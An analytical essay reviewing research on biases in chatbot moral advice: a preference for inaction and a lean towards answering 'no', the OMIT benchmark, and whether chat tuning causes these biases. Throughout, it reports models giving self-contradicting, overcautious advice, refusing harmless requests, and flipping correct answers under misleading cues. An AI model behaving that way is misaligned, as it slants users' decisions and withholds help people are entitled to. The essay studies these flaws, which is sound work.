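Study 2, with 474 people, used reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models again preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People showed no such bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model without the "no" bias.

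Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example of this kind of inconsistency, in which a person is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model answers no when asked whether the person should leave the call and help, and also when asked whether they should stay on the call instead of helping.

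In these everyday cases, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. If those figures are full gaps, like the 30 points in the worked example, the bias towards "no" was about 2 points in people and 5 to 17 points in the models. Even the smallest gap among the models was about twice the gap in people, so GPT-4o, which didn't show the bias in the earlier dilemmas, seems to have shown it here.

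The models were also more altruistic than people in the collective-action problems, but this depended on whether altruism required action. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time, on average, when it required none.

The same arithmetic helps explain this. Starting from 50%, a pull of about 25 points towards altruism and another of about 25 towards inaction would bring the rate to nearly 100% when they point the same way and leave it at 50% when they oppose each other. If so, the models resembled people only on questions where the two biases offset each other. The true pulls may be larger, since 99.25% is already close to the maximum.

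The studies have limits. The models date from 2024, and 13 moral dilemmas is a small set. Maier told Dolan that the team did not test whether the biased advice changes what users think. A fourth study compared models with and without fine-tuning to investigate where the biases come from.

In April 2025, Oh and Demberg showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not stand. Rewording a question, as Cheung and colleagues did, shows that models favour the answer "no", but not which feature of that answer causes the preference.

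### What attracts a model to "no"

The "no" bias is not confined to moral questions, as we would expect if it were a form of moral caution. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes–no questions with multiple-choice questions that drew on the same factual knowledge, and found that models gave more negative answers in the yes–no format. The study links this more to the form of a negative reply than to its meaning.

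*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. It found that they instead leaned towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, turning a neutral choice between A and B into a yes–no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

The lean varies with language and phrasing. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found a lean towards "no" on plain questions in every combination of model and language, averaging 11 points by the half-gap measure used above. The size of the lean depended mostly on the combination. When the questions were negative, as in "Isn't it right to…?", its direction changed from case to case.

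A "no" differs from a "yes" in three ways at once: it is a different word, it usually comes second in "answer yes or no", and it rejects what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them. The study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google under 23 settings, in 1.35 million trials. Reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no" isolates the effect of position. Replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B shows whether a model still leans towards rejecting. The basic measure is

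$$b = p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability that the model picks a course of action when "yes" stands for it, and $p_{\text{no}}$ the probability when "no" does. The model in the worked example would score −0.30.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with its reasoning switched off, close to the maximum. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. With neutral labels, Huang detected no lean towards rejection (+0.04). Some of this model's replies were unusable, so the exact size of the bias is uncertain, but it seems clear that the bias came from the word and the position.

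Some newer models have the reverse pattern. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on the ordinary measure and would have passed a test that only flipped the question. With neutral labels, it leaned towards the affirmative answer by 0.42, more than any other model in the study. It tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed the same action. The "no" bias therefore varies between chatbots, and a yes–no test can hide a bias as well as exaggerate one.

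Huang also found that the bias was large on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and almost absent where it clearly favoured one option. Reasoning reduced the largest biases, shrinking Sonnet 4.5's gap by 0.70, but it did not remove every component of the bias in every model.

When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing "yes" or "no", two judge models both identified a definite decision in 97.5% of replies. Those decisions closely matched the models' ratings of the same courses of action on numerical scales (a median correlation of 0.87). People who ask open questions may therefore rarely encounter the "no" bias. Huang's results don't show whether the same is true of the preference for inaction, because the study scored answers by whether they served the greater good or followed a rule, and either could require action.

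### The OMIT benchmark

Cheung and colleagues used 13 dilemmas, too few to compare models in detail. Lee and colleagues built a larger test, OMIT, from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in an older collection called MoralChoice. GPT-5 rewrote them as pairs like the deer case, and 657 of the pairs were usable. The rewriting instructions excluded versions in which a boss or commander was about to act, because a model might decline to interfere because that person was in charge.

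GPT-4.1 mini then answered every pair in five roles, each limited to one school of moral philosophy, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. Lee and colleagues kept the 218 pairs on which at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The models being tested answered without a role.

Each pair of answers falls into one of three groups, and the three rates add up to one:

- The omission bias rate is the share of pairs with "no" to both questions, which means inaction both times.
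- The action bias rate is the share with "yes" to both.
- The frame-consistent rate is the share with one "yes" and one "no", which means the model favoured the same outcome both times.

The table gives the results for the eight models in the main test and five more from the paper's appendix. The last column, calculated from the three rates, is the share of all answers that were "no".

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent | Answers that were "no" |
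|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | 42% |
| *Appendix:* GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 | 61% |
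| DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 | 59% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 | 49% |

In the main test, the omission bias rate ranged from 0.063 to 0.550. The larger model had the lower rate in each of the three open families, with the biggest drop in Llama, from 0.491 to 0.110. Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general effect of size, since models of different sizes may also differ in their data and tuning. The appendix models, which are mostly newer, had rates between 0.060 and 0.252.

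A model that answered by tossing a coin would say "no" to both questions 25% of the time, so some of these pairs can come from inconsistency rather than a preference for "no". The rates therefore support a weaker claim than Lee and colleagues' conclusion that no model is entirely free of omission bias. Comparing the omission bias rate ("no" to both) with the action bias rate ("yes" to both) is more informative. Gemma 3 12B said "no" to both questions about sixty times as often as it said "yes" to both. GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash said "yes" to both more often than "no" to both, which is not evidence of a preference for inaction.

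The absolute figures also reflect how Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas. The eight main models had an average omission bias rate of 0.30 on the 218 selected pairs, compared with 0.17 on a random sample from all 657 usable pairs. The selection makes differences between models easier to see, but it overstates how often a model would favour inaction on an ordinary ambiguous dilemma.

A more basic limitation is that "no" means inaction in both versions of every OMIT dilemma. The benchmark includes the first and third of the four deer questions but not the other two, so a model that prefers inaction and a model that prefers the word "no" get the same score. In the notation used earlier, OMIT measures only the sum $i + n$, which is the share of "no" answers minus 50. For Gemma 3 12B this sum is about 27 points, and the data don't show how much of it comes from each preference. The prompts also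 end with "Answer yes or no", so a preference for the second option listed would raise the score too.

Researchers can't fix this by measuring a model's "no" bias in another test and subtracting it, because the bias seems to depend heavily on the kind of question. In Huang's test, which asked whether the model approved of or opposed a course of action, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of −0.91 corresponds to a pull of about 45 points towards "no". In OMIT, which asks what the model will do, its pulls towards inaction and towards "no" add up to only about 9 points. Separating the two pulls in OMIT would require asking all four questions about each dilemma.

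### Prompts that reduce the bias and prompts that increase it

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of changing the prompt. The table shows average rates for the eight main models.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a general moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
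| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then answer | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
| Give a tentative answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Thinking step by step lowered the omission bias rate in all eight models. On average, omission bias and action bias became equally common, so the models no longer favoured inaction overall. But they still contradicted themselves on 28% of pairs, compared with 36% when they answered directly. Gemma 3 12B's omission bias rate fell from 55.0% to 9.6%, while its action bias rate rose from 0.9% to 23.4%.

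The worst result came from asking a model to imagine the same situation with the default reversed, although this prompt seems the most directly aimed at the problem. It raised the omission bias rate in every model, and to 0.963 in Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues suggest that both harmful prompts fail because they ask for a tentative answer first. If that answer favours inaction, the reasoning that follows may only justify it.

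The explanation is plausible but doesn't cover every case. Stating a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 0.491 to 0.896, even though it involves no tentative answer. Small models may handle some multi-step prompts badly.

To see what step-by-step reasoning changed, Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had said "no" to both questions without it. With reasoning, the model favoured the same outcome both times in 270 cases, still said "no" twice in 174, and switched to "yes" twice in 73. The reasoning mentioned a moral principle or duty in about 61% of the cases that became consistent and about 62% of those that switched to the opposite bias, compared with 45% of those that did not change. Appeals to principle were therefore associated with changed answers, whether the model became consistent or just replaced one bias with the other.

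### Is a preference for inaction a mistake?

Ritov and Baron think the preference for inaction is a mistake, at least when the person deciding knows the consequences of both options. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, with all of them drawn at random from the same population. Before the draw, everyone in that population would want the person to act, because acting lowers their own risk of dying. Ritov and Baron add that defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm usually appeal to intuitions about particular cases, but those intuitions are what is in dispute.

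This argument persuades people who judge choices by their results, but not those who believe that killing is a different kind of wrong from letting die. In OMIT, Lee and colleagues state that their measure does not imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

An adviser has more practical reasons for caution. Ritov and Baron accept that distinguishing acts from omissions is usually reasonable, partly because harmful omissions often come from ignorance, while harmful acts are more often intended. They also think it is normally wise to find out more before acting. A chatbot gets only one side of a story and can't check it. If someone describes a quarrel with their brother in four sentences and asks whether to cut him off, "not yet" may be good advice whatever he did.

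The fact that a plan is already under way can also be evidence in its favour. As an example of the danger, Lee and colleagues describe a biased model that would let a scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if it were unscheduled. But an operation is usually scheduled because a doctor judged that the patient needed it, so an adviser who doesn't know the medical facts has some reason to treat the schedule as evidence.

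These reasons are weaker in the experiments than in real decisions. OMIT's prompts state what will follow from each answer, so no facts about the outcomes are hidden, and the default differs between versions only because the researchers changed it. Missing information also isn't always a good reason to wait. When Ritov and Baron told people that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, but that no test could identify them, the death rate people would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4 in 10,000. The overall risk was the same, and waiting would not have revealed which children were vulnerable. A chatbot, by contrast, can often get missing information by asking the user a question before it recommends anything.

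Researchers also disagree about how much of the human behaviour is a bias. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question both whether parents' reluctance to vaccinate shows a preference for omission and whether it is an error. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes judging each bias in a language model by how well it works in practice, since many human shortcuts work most of the time.

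By that standard, a useful preference for inaction would be strong when an action can't be undone and the facts are unclear, and weak when delay causes the harm, as it does for the injured deer. Neither Cheung and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report how the preference changes with reversibility or missing facts. Their results show that models lean towards inaction, or lean towards it more than people do, but not whether they do so when inaction is the better choice.

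Comparison with people makes the models' bias towards inaction harder to defend as ordinary prudence. Ritov and Baron report that people in positions of responsibility can show a bias towards acting, so a cautious default isn't simply what human advisers would do. Most people in the vaccination experiments had no bias, and the advice a person got from friends would depend on whom they asked, whereas a widely used chatbot with a bias slants its advice the same way for everyone.

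The "no" bias has no comparable defence, because it changes the advice when only the wording has changed. It also does the most harm when the question is "Should I do this?", which is how people tend to ask. "Yes" then means acting, so both biases push the model towards "no". In the worked example, the model favours action only 20% of the time when the question is worded this way.

A user can check for a "no" bias by asking both "Should I quit my job?" and "Should I stay in my job?" and seeing if the answer is "no" both times. The user can't detect a preference for inaction this way, because a model that always favours doing nothing will give answers that agree, "no" to quitting and "yes" to staying. To detect that preference, the user would have to change what doing nothing leads to, for example by asking, "I've handed in my notice and can still withdraw it. Should I?"

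## Does tuning cause the preference for inaction?

The preference for inaction and the "no" bias could come from how companies tune a model into a chatbot, or from the text it learned from before that. Study 4 by Cheung and colleagues tests this most directly by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the version that Meta tuned for chat, and Centaur, which a group of cognitive scientists made by tuning Llama on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chat version showed both biases strongly, and the other two showed neither.

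In their abstract, Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases "likely arise" from tuning models for use as chatbots. Maier went further, telling Dolan that aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour had "induced" the biases. The stronger claim depends on which other explanations can be ruled out by comparisons with the base model and Centaur.

### What Centaur is

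Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101. This dataset describes 160 psychology experiments in plain language, including gambling, memory and learning tasks, and records nearly 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They computed the usual next-token loss only on the tokens that recorded a participant's choice. Centaur therefore learned to predict which option people pick, and had no training in writing helpful replies.

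The original weights stayed fixed. Binz and colleagues added small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters, alongside them. Leaving out a scaling constant, a layer's weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only 8 columns and $A$ only 8 rows. If $W$ is a square matrix with 8,192 rows, it holds about 67 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000. Across the whole model the adapters add 0.15% to the parameter count. Training took one pass through the data and about five days on a single GPU.

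In Study 4, Centaur, like the chat model, learned to respond to the dilemmas, but it showed neither bias, so tuning as such doesn't produce these biases. This answers the objection that tuning may only have taught the chat model to respond, and so revealed a bias it already had.

However, this control is limited because Centaur was trained on human choices, which could have weakened a preference for inaction in the base model. Its training data, Psych-101, contained no moral decision-making, which Binz and colleagues held out to test Centaur on something new, so any weakening would have had to carry over from other tasks.

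People also tend to prefer inaction, though less than chatbots do, so a model that imitated people well should have shown some of that preference. Either Centaur didn't learn it, or Study 4 couldn't detect a preference as small as the human one. In the second case, the base model could also have had a preference of that size that went undetected.

### Four premises

The argument that tuning causes the biases in chatbots has four premises:

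1. The chat version of Llama 3.1 has the biases.
2. The base version lacks them.
3. The two versions differ only in tuning.
4. What holds for Llama 3.1 holds for other chatbots.

There is good evidence that the chat version has the biases on the dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues used, but it may not have them in general. In the OMIT benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the 8B chat version of Llama 3.1 answered "no" far more often than "yes", but the 70B version, the natural counterpart to Centaur, split almost evenly.

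**The base version lacks them.** This premise is the weakest, because a base model can score close to 50% without being neutral. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers? (2024)* found that an untuned Llama 3 8B playing two-player games mostly chose actions based on their order in the prompt. If researchers reverse the order in half the trials, such a model will pick each action half the time regardless of the dilemma, so its measured preference for inaction will be zero.

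A base model can also be easily swayed by wording and yet hardly show it. Huang fitted a curve to each chatbot's answers that separates how far the wording pulls a model from how decisively it answers:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right).$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of choosing the same course of action under two opposite wordings, $\theta$ is the model's own rating of that course compared with the alternative, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $m$ is the pull of the wording. The smaller $s$ is, the more sharply the model switches from one answer to the other as $\theta$ crosses the tipping point.

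If a model is evenly balanced on a dilemma ($\theta = 0$) and has a pull of $m = 0.1$, the two wordings give answers 46 points apart when $s = 0.1$ but only 6 points apart when $s = 0.9$. Huang's models, all tuned, had $s$ values from 0.03 to 0.95. An indecisive base model, with a high $s$, could therefore have the same $m$ as its chat version and look almost unbiased.

A bias can also go undetected in a very decisive model, because wording makes little difference when the model clearly favours one side. Gemini 3 Flash scored near zero on the ordinary yes–no test, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. In the fit, its low score came from two large pulls that offset each other, one towards the word "no" and one towards the first option. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off also scored near zero, but it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, so its score is much better evidence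 that wording had little effect.

A modest lean is even harder to detect with a small set of dilemmas. Study 1 used 13. If a base model's lean varied across dilemmas with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 13 dilemmas would be uncertain by about 14 points either way, so a true lean of 10 points would be indistinguishable from none.

There is direct evidence that base models can have the "no" bias. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) put 6,600 factual yes–no questions to 12 models, six base and six tuned, from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Half the right answers were "yes" and half "no", yet Bhatt and Ivanova report a moderate lean towards "no" across all the models. The table shows how far Llama 3.1 8B's answers departed from an even split, and how accurate it was before and after a correction described below.

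| Questions | Lean, base | Lean, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20.3 points | 15.9 points | 74.2% → 86.6% | 78.8% → 84.6% |
| Reading short stories | 41.0 points | 13.1 points | 59.0% → 87.9% | 86.6% → 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 18.5 points | 3.6 points | 79.0% → 87.0% | 86.3% → 86.3% |
| Everyday knowledge | 30.5 points | 12.2 points | 65.9% → 72.5% | 75.0% → 75.5% |

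A model with a lean of 41 points gave one of the two answers 91% of the time. In all four sets, the base model leaned more than the tuned one. Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for this by averaging the log-probabilities of "yes" and of "no" over 100 sample questions and subtracting those averages from the model's scores on the remaining questions. This raised the base model's accuracy on the stories by 29 points, almost to the tuned model's level. The base model's general preference for one word had hidden its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

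These results show that base models can prefer "no", but not that the base model in Study 4 did so on moral dilemmas. The preference is specific to the task. A correction fitted to one set of questions kept most of its benefit on another set only 22% of the time, and only 10% of the time when Bhatt and Ivanova moved it to another model or prompt format. The prompts also included two worked examples, and earlier work cited in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators (2026)* shows that such examples can skew a model towards the most recent or most common answer.

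The weights of the base and chat versions differ only in tuning, since Meta made the chat version from the base. But the prompts also differ, because no single format is fair to both a base model and a chat model. Centaur adds a third format, because its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face recommends marking choices with the double angle brackets used in training.

Even with the question of format settled, the comparison covers Meta's whole post-training process, including instruction tuning, preference tuning and safety training. Study 4 can therefore support the claim that something in that process produced the biases, but not the narrower claim that RLHF did.

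Tuning can have opposite effects in different model families, so results from one family may not hold for others. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases (2026)* measured how often models flipped, meaning that a misleading cue in the prompt made them abandon a correct answer. Among the cases classed as either flipped or resisted, tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate from 0.3% to 47% but lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's from 54% to 24%. Three other families followed Llama's pattern, so testing Qwen alone would have wrongly suggested that tuning generally makes models less likely to flip.

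The biases also vary a good deal among chat-tuned models. GPT-4o lacked the "no" bias in Study 2, some of the newest models Huang tested leaned towards the affirmative answer, and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action on OMIT. If tuning causes the preference for inaction, it must do so through something whose presence or amount varies between tuning recipes.

Even a plausible claim that tuning causes a behaviour needs to be checked against a base model. *SoundnessBench (2026)* found that language models judge research proposals too kindly, and considered whether tuning had made them agreeable. But a base version of Qwen3.5 recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals, and the tuned version recognised 19.2%, so tuning doesn't seem to explain the leniency in this model. The result doesn't show whether tuning causes a preference for inaction.

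### Could tuning have exaggerated a lean that was already there?

Pretraining and tuning may both contribute: pretraining could create a slight preference for inaction, which tuning then sharpens by concentrating probability on the answer the model already favours. For example, raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them turns a 60–40 lean into about 84–16 but leaves 50–50 unchanged.

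Whether sharpening could produce a preference for inaction depends on how the base model answers both versions of a dilemma. In the deer case, suppose the base model gives inaction a probability of 60% both when the friend is waiting for an instruction and when the friend is about to kill the deer. Sharpening raises both figures to 84%, so a faint preference for inaction becomes a strong one. Now suppose the two figures are 60% and 40%. Sharpening changes them to 84% and 16%. The average probability of inaction is still 50%, but the model now strongly prefers keeping the deer alive in both versions.

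Sharpening is therefore enough only if the base model already leans slightly towards inaction in both versions of most dilemmas. Its average may not show this. If it gave inaction a probability of 55% on four-fifths of the questions and 30% on the rest, the average would be exactly 50%. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 would bring the average to 56%, and using the twentieth power would bring it to 79%. So a report that the base model had no bias on average doesn't rule sharpening out, and researchers would need its probabilities for each question.

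Preference tuning sharpens existing leans when annotators favour replies that the starting model already finds likely. Write $\alpha$ for the strength of that preference and $g$ for any extra reward that raters give to advice against acting. If the base model is the starting point, the log-odds of inaction after tuning are

$$L_{\text{tuned}} = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right) L_{\text{base}} + \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

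The bracketed term sharpens any preference the base model already has, and the last term shifts the model towards inaction on every dilemma, including those where the base model was undecided or favoured acting. The table compares fourth-power sharpening with a shift just strong enough to turn an even split into 84% for inaction.

| Probability of inaction before tuning | After sharpening alone | After a push alone |
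|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 60% | 84% | 88% |

The dilemmas that can distinguish the two explanations are those where the base model leaned towards action, because there the explanations predict opposite answers. They predict similar answers where the base model already leaned towards inaction.

Neither explanation requires strong preferences in the training data. With $\beta = 0.1$, fourth-power sharpening would follow if annotators chose a reply that was twice as likely as its rival under the base model about 55% of the time. The push in the table would follow if they chose advice against acting 54% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, they would have to choose advice against acting 69% of the time to produce the same push.

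There is good evidence that tuned models give more extreme answers. An early study by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues used MoralChoice, the collection that supplies OMIT's dilemmas. The Decoder reported that most models were unsure about the ambiguous cases, but GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 had clear preferences and largely agreed with one another. The researchers attributed the agreement to tuning on human preferences. It could also arise if tuning sharpened the same slight preferences that the base models had already learned from similar text.

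Sharpening alone can't explain how tuning changes answers to every kind of question, though. When researchers limited Llama 70B to "yes" or "no" on political questions, its average probability of "yes" fell from 55% before tuning to 50% after, while the spread grew from 9 points to 41. If the base model's probabilities followed a bell curve, about 71% of them were above one half. Extreme sharpening would have pushed those towards 100% and the others towards zero, making the average roughly 70%. The average was actually 50%, so tuning also moved some answers from "yes" to "no". This is a rough calculation about political questions, and nobody has published the equivalent figures for Study 4's dilemmas.

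Centaur can't settle whether tuning causes the preference for inaction, because its next-token loss rewarded matching how often people chose each option and didn't reward exaggerating a preference beyond that rate. If the base model slightly preferred inaction, that preference would stay slight in Centaur or move towards the human rate, while preference tuning could have magnified it in the chat version.

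### Where a push towards inaction could come from

Cheung and colleagues suspect that the preference for inaction comes from the judgements that go into tuning. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, they warn that the intuitions of laypeople and of the researchers who develop models "can be a bad guide to moral AI". Possible sources of the preference include laypeople's intuitions, researchers' intuitions and safety training, but the evidence for all three is indirect.

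Raters may prefer cautious advice. If a chatbot tells someone to report a colleague and it goes badly, the advice looks reckless, whereas harm that follows advice to stay out of it is easier to blame on circumstances. People in Baron and Ritov's experiments judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, so raters who imagine bad outcomes could well mark down advice to act. If tuning amplified this preference, that would also explain why chatbots prefer inaction more than people do. But the studies of preference data described so far counted hedges, length and flattery, and did not record whether the preferred reply recommended acting, which is the most important evidence missing for this explanation.

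A preference for caution doesn't obviously explain the "no" bias, since people in Study 2 didn't have that bias. It might if "no" usually meant inaction in the training questions. For example, if raters favour inaction and nine in ten requests for advice take the form "Should I do this?", a model that learned to favour the word "no" would earn almost as much reward as one that learned to favour inaction. A single preference among raters could then produce both biases. This is conjecture, but it resembles the way models learn to refuse harmless requests containing the word "kill".

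Maier adds that companies might not notice inconsistent advice, because asking people how much they like a model's replies won't expose it. A rater who reads "No, don't leave the call" sees nothing wrong with it, and neither does another rater who reads "No, don't stay on the call". Only someone who reads both can see the contradiction. This better explains how the biases could survive tuning than why they would arise.

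Safety training could contribute because it teaches models to decline harmful requests, often in words close to "no", and a model might extend that habit to the advice it gives. If so, models that refuse more should also recommend inaction more. Llama 3 8B refused far more harmless requests than Qwen 2.5 7B in Al Hasan and Biswas's test, and the later Llama 3.1 8B had a higher omission bias rate than Qwen3.5 9B on OMIT. These results loosely fit the prediction, but they can't establish a connection because they cover only two model families and the two tests used different versions of each.

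Written guidelines could have the same effect if they tell raters or judge models to favour the safer course. Their effect is easier to investigate than that of personal taste, because a researcher can delete a sentence from a judge model's instructions and generate the preference data again. Study 4 compared finished models, so its results can't separate the effect of a guideline from the taste of the people who applied it. Lee and colleagues didn't examine training either, but they describe doing so as the natural next step.

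### An experiment that would decide

The first part needs no new training. Researchers would give a base model and its chat version a few hundred dilemmas, each in all four wordings, to measure the bias towards inaction and the bias towards "no" separately. OMIT's 657 usable pairs would be enough once someone had written the two missing questions for each. Reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, as Huang did, would isolate the effect of the word itself. Researchers would also need a prompt format in which the base model answers reliably.

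The researchers could then plot the chat model's log-odds of inaction against the base model's, with one point for each question. If tuning only sharpened the base model's preferences, the points would fall on a steep line through the origin. If it only pushed the model toward inaction, they would fall on a line with a slope of 1 that passes above the origin. The researchers could also raise the base model's probabilities to a power and see whether its answers then resemble the chat model's. If they did, and also showed the chat model's biases, sharpening would be a sufficient explanation.

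If a push toward inaction remained, the next step would be to train several copies of one base model that differ in a single respect. An open recipe such as Tülu 3 or OLMo 3 would suit this because its data are public. One copy would use the unchanged recipe to confirm that it produces the biases, and each of the others would test one explanation.

| Change to the training | Result that would support the explanation |
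|---|---|
| Balance the advice pairs, so that the preferred reply recommends acting as often as not acting | The pull towards inaction shrinks, which points to a taste for caution in the preference data |
| Replace the safety examples with the same number of ordinary ones | Either pull shrinks, which points to harm-avoidance data |
| Remove cautionary principles from the judge model's instructions and relabel the pairs | The pull towards inaction shrinks, which points to written guidelines |
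| Reword half the advice questions so that "no" means acting | The pull towards "no" shrinks and the pull towards inaction stays, which points to lopsided wording |

Changing the safety examples could also change other behaviour, including how often the model answers at all, so refusals would have to be counted separately from advice against acting. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the pulls vary by chance. Repeating the experiment on a second model family would guard against another exception like Qwen.

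Centaur suggests that the compute needed would be manageable. Training its adapters took five days on one GPU for a 70-billion-parameter model and a dataset of about 254 million tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model would need much less. Small adapters might not reproduce every effect of full tuning, which is another reason to start with the unchanged recipe. If that copy didn't develop the biases, comparing it with the other copies couldn't show what causes them.

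## Other judgement biases: added by tuning or brought out by it

The evidence on inaction comes from a few comparisons. For other biases that psychologists have found in people, researchers have also tuned different base models on the same data to see whether a bias depends on the base model or the tuning data.

### Three biases and one score

In the decoy effect, adding an option that nobody should want changes which of the other options people choose. Suppose a shopper can buy a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 or a $350 phone with a rating of 60, and prefers the cheaper one. The shop then adds a $400 phone with a rating of 50. The new phone is worse than the $350 phone and costs more, so it should make no difference. But adding it makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone.

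The certainty effect is a preference for guaranteed outcomes. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, but a guaranteed $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair of options is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four, so a consistent person would choose the same prize both times.

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. It can lead someone to accept the argument "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things. Therefore some diamonds are transparent things." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. Someone who accepts this argument but sees the flaw when the nouns are invented words such as "zint" and "thade" shows belief bias.

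Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested language models for all three. They wrote a treatment set of questions containing the feature that triggers the bias and a control set without it. The bias score is the difference in how often a model chooses a target answer:

$$\text{bias score} = p_{\text{treatment}}(\text{target}) - p_{\text{control}}(\text{target}).$$

The target is the phone that the decoy makes look good, or the $3,000 prize. A model that picks the target in 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20. A positive score indicates the same bias people show, and a negative score indicates the opposite bias. For belief bias, the target is the correct verdict, and the score is how often a model reaches it when common knowledge points to the same answer, minus how often it does so when the words are invented.

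### Higher scores after tuning

Itzhak and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 and two pairs of base and tuned models. The decoy test has two rows because the target can be either the more expensive or the cheaper product.

| Bias score | GPT-3, base | GPT-3, instruction-tuned | GPT-3, with RLHF | Mistral 7B, base → tuned | T5 11B, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.09 → 0.17 |
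| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Decoy, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.03 → 0.24 | 0.02 → −0.18 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.15 → 0.20 |

The certainty and belief scores rose in every family, although the rise in T5's certainty score was too small to rule out chance. The decoy results were mixed. Tuned T5 scored −0.18 when the target was the more expensive product, because it almost always chose that product without a decoy, so a decoy could only make it choose that product less often.

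Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning either introduces these biases or amplifies them, but a base model that chooses by position can look unbiased here too. Base GPT-3 chose the last product listed almost every time. Because the study used every order of the options, a model that always picks the last one would pick the target 50% of the time from two products and 33% of the time from three, giving a decoy score of −0.17. GPT-3's scores were −0.15 and −0.17. With two lotteries, such a model would get a certainty score of exactly 0, as GPT-3 did.

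Base Mistral may also have had a certainty bias that its low score didn't reflect. When the prompt began with a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's 0.29. These examples contained no lotteries, so they probably brought out a bias the model already had. The other base models' scores stayed low with similar examples, so this explanation may not apply to them.

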